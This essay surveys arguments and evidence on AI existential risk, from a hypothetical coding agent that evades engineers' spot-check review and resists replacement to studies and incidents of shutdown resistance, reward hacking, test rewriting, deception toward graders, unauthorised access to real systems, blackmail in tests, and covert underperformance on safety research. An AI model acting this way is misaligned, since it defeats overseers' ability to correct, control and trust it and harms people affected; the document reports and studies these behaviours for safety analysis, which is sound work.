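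Some of their shared forecasts were too cautious. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that it could not work alone for long periods before strong AGI. Agents now run for days, and a Claude model has settled the invariant subspace problem with little human help. AI capabilities have advanced faster than both camps expected, but people still do most jobs, as they forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and adoption predicts this pattern, though the faster progress makes their long timetable for strong AGI harder to rely on.

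They have since adjusted their emphasis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought the pace of social change would depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

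### A planner that needs approval

Suppose a company uses an AI to maintain the software behind thousands of online shops, and the AI plans far better than anyone at the company. It has no email account or money, and can only propose code changes, which an engineer approves or rejects. To test how much power it has, suppose also that it aims to keep running after its owners decide to replace it, which they would resist. Whether a real system would have such an aim is a separate question.

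If the engineers understand every change and all its consequences, the AI can achieve very little against their wishes. They will reject a change that copies the AI to another computer. The AI can improve the shops so much that replacing it would be expensive, but the owners can see this happening and decide whether the benefit is worth the dependence. The AI then has the influence of an excellent employee, and the owners can still stop using it.

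However, an engineer can understand what a change does without seeing where it leads, just as a beginner can follow each of a grandmaster's moves and still walk into a trap. The engineers might approve a faster way of storing customer records, then another improvement that depends on it. After a year, they might find that no other system can maintain the result, even though every change did exactly what the AI said it would. Full review therefore rules out many plans, but not those whose separate steps all look worthwhile.

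Now suppose the AI writes code as fast as the agents that rewrote Bun, which reached 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful engineer can check 300 lines an hour, the company would need 260 engineers reading at once to check all of it. It has 13, so they read one change in 20, chosen at random. The AI's plan needs 20 harmful changes, and finding any one of them would expose it.

| | Chance that a plan of 20 changes goes unnoticed | Chance that a plan of 100 changes goes unnoticed |
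|---|---|---|
| Engineers recognise every harmful change they read | 36% | 0.6% |
| Engineers recognise half of them | 60% | 8% |

Spot checks usually stop plans that need many harmful changes but often miss plans that need only a few, so the AI's advantage in planning matters a great deal. A better planner needs fewer harmful changes and can make each one harder to recognise. One change may be enough, because the rule that sends changes to an engineer for approval is also software, and if the AI can alter that rule, it no longer needs approval for anything.

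The company can prevent that by applying Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege. It can put the approval software and the payment system out of the AI's reach, and have engineers read every change to a few other sensitive parts. That would restore most of the protection of full review where it matters most. The remaining danger is a route through some part that nobody thought to list as sensitive, and a better planner is good at finding such routes. These protections also slow the company's work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that businesses will always be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish, but they expect the added risk to hold businesses back.

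The AI was equally clever in both versions, but people could understand more of its work in one than in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that access and oversight decide how much power intelligence brings, though their critics are also right that people will feel pressure to give useful AI more access and less oversight.

### The software that other institutions run on

The imaginary company could lose control of its own shops, but real software spreads much further. Banks, hospitals and power companies build on components that outsiders write, so a coding agent that works on a popular component can affect institutions that never decided to use AI. Most of these institutions also run software with flaws that let an outsider do something the program should forbid. An agent that finds such a flaw can gain access that nobody granted it.

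AI has become very good at finding software flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

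Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. At that rate, twice as many recorded flaws means twice as many exploited ones, roughly 1,400 instead of fewer than 700.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects will be slow but thinks its risks are abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their case for safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability. Programs that find flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have gained more from them because they know their own systems better and can search them first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition this time,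 especially for schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few security staff.

Defenders benefit only if they repair the flaws they find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of those its AI has discovered, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have good reasons to fix others later. Still, slow institutions delay the repairs that would keep a hostile agent out, just as they delay AI's effect on jobs.

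On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newest American standards are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

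This is the clearest evidence so far that thinking alone can lead to power. No bank gave the models access to its systems, and nobody had to adopt a new product, because the weaknesses were in mathematics that institutions everywhere already relied on. But two companies and a government gained the power, rather than the models, because they controlled the results and decided what to do with them. An agent that made the same discovery during an unsupervised run could gain that power itself if it used the discovery before anyone knew. It would still have to turn a mathematical weakness into a working attack on a particular system.

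### How far software reaches into the physical world

Physical machines spread far more slowly than software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, but people did not begin to see self-driving cars as a serious practical idea until a contest in 2007. Electric power took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

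The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people do wouldn't need decades of practice. That is a good answer about learning, but learning quickly doesn't make concrete set faster or produce a million robots. *AI 2027* agrees that factories will be harder to automate than offices, though it expects AI to help with both the engineering and the paperwork.

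An AI that turned against people today would still depend on them for electricity, replacement chips and repairs. If it shut down the economy, it would soon stop running. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that outthinking humans would be enough to replace them in the near future, though it will weaken as companies put more robots into mines, factories and power stations. It protects people much less against damage. A fault in control software can, within seconds, stop a power station that took years to build. An agent that could credibly threaten to cause such faults would have power over people long before it could do without them.

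## Whether training on code can produce harmful aims

In the example of the company that maintains online shops, the AI made itself hard to replace because it aimed to keep running after its owners decided to replace it. That aim was an assumption of the example. Supporting premise 6, that such an agent may use its power harmfully, requires a reason to expect similar aims in real systems. Engineers don't write these aims into coding agents, so the aims would have to come from training.

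Saying that an AI "wants" something can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the system behaves as if it pursues an aim, as any agent does when it keeps editing code until the tests pass. The second is that the aim persists, so the system pursues it in a different job or when nobody is checking. The third is that the aim conflicts with what people want. An aim can persist without doing harm, as when a chess engine pursues checkmate in every game, and a chatbot may give one vicious reply and never do it again. The worry about existential risk requires all three claims to be true of the same aim.

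### Why power is useful for almost any aim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent can have reason to seek power without valuing it for its own sake, and Bostrom later developed the argument. An agent that aims to cure a disease, win a lawsuit or fix every bug in a program will make more progress with more money and computing power, and it can't continue if someone switches it off. Researchers call gaining resources and staying switched on instrumental goals, because they are useful for reaching other goals.

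This is hard to fault as a claim about what is useful. But most people could also achieve more with a billion dollars, and few try to steal it, because they have other values, they might get caught, and much of what they want doesn't require that much money.

Critics argue that coding agents may acquire only short-term aims, because they practise on tasks that end within minutes or hours. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing one repair this evening, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off first. Preventing that would raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point, so resisting would make success less likely if it carried more than a 1% risk of being caught and stopped. Now suppose the agent wants to fix as many bugs as it can, for as long as it can, and its owners plan to replace it tonight. If it has a 10% chance of resisting successfully, and could then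 fix another 10,000 bugs, it can expect to fix 1,000 more on average by resisting and none by complying.

The objection is therefore good if the aims are bounded, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a bounded task can still give an agent a reason to resist interruption. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, in some versions of the test as often as 97% of the time, and some did so despite instructions not to. The aim of finishing the problems could be enough to explain this.

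The other weakness is that short tasks don't guarantee short-term aims. A model that aims to complete the current task will earn the same reward as one that aims to score well on every task it ever gets, so training doesn't favor either one.

### How passing the test becomes the target

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. For example, a repair to the shop's program might give the right page count only for the number that the test covers.

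Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a bug it can't fix. Seven are honest and fail, while one rewrites the test so that it always passes. The average score is 0.125, so the cheating attempt gets +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125. Training therefore makes only the cheating more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports a suspicion that many of the tasks companies use for this training are faulty or impossible, in which case they mainly teach models to cheat.

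*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the work. In 72% of the cases where a model cheated, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). These rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, sometimes in ways the rules explicitly prohibited.

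Models that cheat in the same way may have learned different things. One may have learned a single trick, such as skipping the difficult tests. Another may have a general habit of looking for flaws in checks, and a third may aim to score well under whatever grader is used. Only the third has anything like a persistent aim, and a high cheating rate doesn't show which of the three a model has learned.

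### How far bad behaviour spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found the first sign that training on code could change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and its tips for making money involved theft and violence.

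*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear in control experiments, where the team trained models on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching examples contained the same kind of code, so insecure code alone wasn't the cause. The misaligned model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly give a user such code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. In a related experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, a model trained on nineteenth-century names for birds began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

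Companies run reinforcement learning on tasks where a model can cheat, though they don't deliberately train their products on sabotaged code. Anthropic studied the effects of such cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). It trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then had it practise in real coding environments from Claude's development. At about the point where successful cheating passed 2% of attempts, misalignment began to rise on all six of the study's measures. A comparison run that discouraged cheating in the same environments didn't show this rise.

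IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* recounts that the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable helped. It kept cheating, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared, much as it had when insecure code was labelled as teaching material.

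The study shows that a realistic coding task can produce broad misbehaviour. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose environments where cheating was possible.

A later Anthropic experiment found much narrower effects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and called the result Hacker Opus. Astral Codex Ten reports that it cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on other tasks. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it the task was graded and making the grader clearly visible.

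The same article discusses an explanation from the blogger nostalgebraist, who suggests that reflexes learned in training, such as a clickbait style of writing, carry over to ordinary use because the model produces them without planning. Plans to reach a goal depend on the situation, so a plan for beating a grader is useless where there is no grader. The explanation fits Hacker Opus but not the sabotage in the 2025 study, and the absence of a grader would offer little protection if a model treated ordinary work as a graded task.

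Training a model to cheat in minor ways may also make it more likely to cheat in ways that cause serious harm. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, such training raised the rate of successful cheating that caused serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, so the model didn't have to generalise very far.

### Whose approval the model seeks

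A model that serves its users and one that seeks a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to tell the two apart by changing what the model believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing these beliefs changes its behaviour.

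The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Telling a model directly what the grader likes would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. The documents also never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to favour a known party, and it usually identified that party.

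They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader's taste in code more strongly. The results changed much less for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

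| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column shows the odds of a broken promise under the first belief divided by the odds under the second. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds early in training and multiplied them by 68 by the late version. In one example, the late model recalled in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and planned what it called "explicit deception". A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

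This is good evidence for the second and third claims on a small scale. The late model favoured the grader in choices as different as quotation marks and honesty, against its developer's wishes. The method also detected cheating. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, but only from 2 to 15 points in another.

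The evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from a single run on mostly short tasks, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, couldn't reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3. That failure is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method wasn't set up well. Either way, the evidence doesn't show that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers to the same degree.

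### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that it never rewards. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks, and in 20 of them it begins by looking for the scoring program. Of those 20, 15 pass, while 40 of the other 80 pass. If training copied attempts in proportion to their reward, the trait's share of the next round would be 15 out of 55, or 27%, up from 20%. An equation that the biologist George Price devised for evolution gives the general rule:

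change in a trait's share = (covariance of the trait with reward) / (average reward)

Dividing the covariance of 0.04 by the average reward of 0.55 gives the same rise of seven percentage points. Reinforcement learning doesn't copy attempts, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to it. In a simple simulation, a trait linked to success became more common even though the trait itself wasn't rewarded. The trait couldn't spread if no attempt showed it at the start.

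In December, van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which presents a more general framework for measuring these pressures. Its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

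Suppose 1,000 rounds of practice are spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, but with 100 kinds of task it gets only ten. The strategy of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the tasks can likewise make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

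But doing what the user meant also works in many environments. Training on varied tasks should weaken narrow tricks whichever general strategy replaces them, and reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader's scores don't match what the user wanted. If that happens often, adding more kinds of flawed task will make the problem worse. The prediction matters for coding agents because developers broaden the agents' training to make them useful outside software.

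### Behaviour on real websites and in cheating tests

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests that were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

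Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents in October. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

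Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and exploited it to finish the calculation. Persistence helps make an agent useful, but here it went past a limit that a careful employee would have respected. Claude's aim was still to complete the task someone had assigned.

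In another case, an AI may have done harm by misunderstanding its situation, without any harmful aim. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was inventing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. The police marked the tip as spam but objected that Anthropic took two months to find and report it.

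Incident reports don't show how common such behaviour is, since they leave out cases where nothing went wrong. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan (2026) also evaluates models privately for AI companies, but says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

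Even the low rates add up. An agent that meets 50 such opportunities in a day has a 33% chance of cheating at least once at a rate of 0.8%, and an 88% chance at 4.1%. This assumes that the opportunities are independent and as tempting as Gray Swan's. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the company recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

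The spread is also evidence that training on code doesn't inevitably produce models that cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the leading coding agents, and their models took the seven best places. A separate test by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found higher rates of cheating but also large differences between models, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on that test, says simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

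A low score, though, may mean either that the model is honest or that it recognised a test in which honesty earns the better mark. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so on that test alone it would have looked fairly trustworthy.

### Training that improves behaviour

If bad habits spread from narrow training, good ones might too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.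 The advice training worked better, which suggests that it taught the model something more general than how to pass the test.

Other teams have had similar results. A small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being improved an OpenAI model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health data alone also reduced reward hacking. A team led by Chloe Li had models read explanations of their intended values before learning how to behave. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the rate of harmful actions in scenarios where an AI faces being shut down fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. But Li's team didn't test whether the improvement would last through later reinforcement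 learning, the kind of training that produces cheating.

Anthropic seems to have fixed one well-known failure, in which Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests from 2025. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail. But Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has since described new failures in test scenarios, where agents altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript.

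Training can also improve behaviour in one setting without fixing it in another. In the 2025 cheating study, safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Benchmarks can miss this because they cover only the settings their designers thought to include.

OpenAI found such a gap in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers noticed that on safety research the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then compared matched coding tasks, and Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as improving capabilities, according to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI has no evidence that this was strategic. One of its researchers, Marcus Williams, suggests that the model treats such tasks as dubious but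 avoids refusing openly. If he is right, the cause is excessive caution, perhaps produced by safety training. The underperformance could still slow work meant to keep later models safe, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

### From cheating to seeking power

A model that rewrites a test takes a few steps, acquires nothing it can keep, and stops when the task ends. To seek power over people, it would have to keep the same aim across many sessions, accept worse results now to gain control later, and hide its plan from the people who inspect its work. Separate copies might also have to cooperate. None of the incidents or cheating tests shows a model doing all of this. The sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 study comes closest, but it occurred in a model that researchers had prepared for the experiment.

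A drive to score well could lead an AI to seek power. A grader is software on a computer, so an agent that controls the computer can give itself perfect marks, but only until someone repairs the grader. A system that cared about its score indefinitely would therefore have the instrumental reasons to seek power that Omohundro described. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes ways a drive to score well could end with people losing control. It calls current misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" and its own analysis speculative.

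Evidence is missing on how far ahead these systems' aims extend. Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences a model follows during a task. Their findings are compatible with a model that stops aiming to satisfy the grader once the task ends, and Hacker Opus's narrow misbehaviour fits that explanation better than it fits a lasting ambition. But agents now work for days at a time, and developers reward them for finishing longer jobs, which favours planning ahead. Experience with short tasks is therefore a weak guide to the aims of later systems.

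An agent can do serious harm without seeking power, because people may already have given it some. Suppose an agent maintains the control software of a power station, and its operators judge it by how few alarms go off. Switching off a faulty sensor improves its score just as repairing the fault would, and the operators see no alarm either way. This is ordinary reward hacking, which models already do in tests. It could cause a disaster even if the agent had no plan to take control, though an accident at one power station would fall far short of human extinction. Premise 6 is only that an agent may use its power harmfully, and cheating makes that plausible. A deliberate and lasting bid for control would require aims that nobody has yet found in a deployed model.

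## How forecasts of capability shape views of existential risk

People who agree about how today's models behave can still disagree widely about how dangerous later ones will be. The six premises help show where they disagree. In this invented example, Ana and Ben both estimate the chance that each premise is true, assuming that all the earlier ones are. Premise 6, that an agent may use its power harmfully, is too vague to be given a probability, so they instead estimate the chance that the agent causes an existential catastrophe.

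| Premise | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding systems are becoming agents | 95% | 95% |
| 2. The work they can do unaided will keep growing | 90% | 60% |
| 3. Their ability will reach beyond code | 80% | 30% |
| 4. The result will outthink humans | 80% | 50% |
| 5. Outthinking humans brings power | 70% | 30% |
| 6. The agent uses that power catastrophically | 40% | 10% |
| All six | 15% | 0.3% |

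Ana's total is 15%, about 60 times Ben's. If Ben studies the evidence on coding agents and accepts all of Ana's figures for premises 2 to 4, his total rises sixfold to 1.6%, still only a tenth of hers. If Ana instead accepts Ben's figures for those premises, her total falls to 2.4%. Agreeing on the three premises closes 9% of the gap between their totals if Ben adopts Ana's figures, and 86% if Ana adopts Ben's.

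This happens because the estimated risk is the product of the probabilities assigned to each premise. Better AI frightens Ana because she already thinks it would probably gain power and might well misuse it. Ben doubts both claims, so he can stay fairly calm even if he concedes that AI will outthink everyone.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct, because people find it hard to estimate each premise as if the earlier ones were true. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is or isn't the kind of technology that keeps surprising everyone. If it is, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 50% chance. Each premise then gets 70% on average, and multiplying six of those gives 12%. The correct answer is 27%, the average of 53% (all six at 90%) and 2% (all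 six at 50%). The 12% is too low because someone who assumes the first few premises are true should conclude that AI is probably the surprising kind and raise the later estimates.

The number of steps also affects the result. Someone who splits premise 5 into getting money, getting machines and avoiding interference, and gives each a 70% chance, ends up with 34% for the whole premise. A pessimist can split safety into steps in the same way. If safety depends on five precautions that each have an 80% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 33%.

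The product also covers only one route to disaster. A person could use AI to make a weapon even if no agent ever gained power of its own, so the total risk from AI should be higher than Ana's or Ben's figure.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this method with 11 claims. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post's author first got about 37.5%, thought that far too high, and adjusted it to 3.38% to account for bias and other outside factors. A year later the estimate was 17.42%. The adjustments had cut the original result by a factor of about 11, so they mattered at least as much as the claims, and the decimal places mean very little.

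### Eight weeks of argument

Real disagreements can be even wider than Ana and Ben's. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them argue for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), later published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the project. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

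The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% over the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this slight convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Lack of effort doesn't explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

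The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points.

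An example from their report shows why even a good crux can do little to narrow the disagreement. A sceptic puts existential risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming event. If the event didn't happen, the sceptic's estimate would fall to 0.41%. If it did, the estimate would rise to 3.37%, more than triple the original but still far below the worried group's.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the aims people intend. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments and looked for evidence in new lethal technologies or real cases of AI seeking power. Many questions about AI's capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes.

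One reason may be that both sides already expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate for such AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. This is 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics, so agreeing that powerful AI was coming did not narrow the gap. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the difference is much too large for that to matter.

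The worried participants and the sceptics disagreed far more about what would happen after that. The median worried participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop aims that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Society's response isn't one of the six premises, but it affects several of them.

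The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad. The sceptics also saw a serious risk, but expected the harm to come much later and more often to stop short of extinction. The thousand-year question covered both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes, and it's unclear which accounts for more of the agreement.

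### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, we can always turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own.

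These are tendencies rather than separate camps. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who saw AI as a tool must have agreed.

The average answers of safety researchers and other academics show where the two groups differ. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

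| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |

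The groups differ most over control, and next most over the two statements about capability. They are surprisingly close on whether AI will have goals and drives, the question that the words "tool" and "agent" bring to mind. The figures for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, so a larger survey could easily produce different results.

Field thinks some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research. Most respondents (63%) had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any aim. Among those familiar with research on supervising AI more capable than humans, only 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But this gap could equally arise because people already worried about AI are more likely to read the research. Field also had respondents read a short article, which for some was a warning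 about AI, and their opinions hardly changed.

Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. People with a strong interest in AI safety were probably more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) breaks public arguments about AI into their premises. The researchers used language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman podcast episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted each guest's premises into facts about the present, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They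 call a contradiction a "root" if it doesn't depend on any of the others.

Beliefs about causes made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, facts about the present 19%, and values 11%. Facts about the present made up a larger share of the guests' premises, at nearly 39%.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun is an optimist, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody could control a superintelligence indefinitely. They differ in their forecasts of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. They also hold different causal beliefs about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. LeCun could accept a forecast of much faster progress and still think the well-behaved systems would win.

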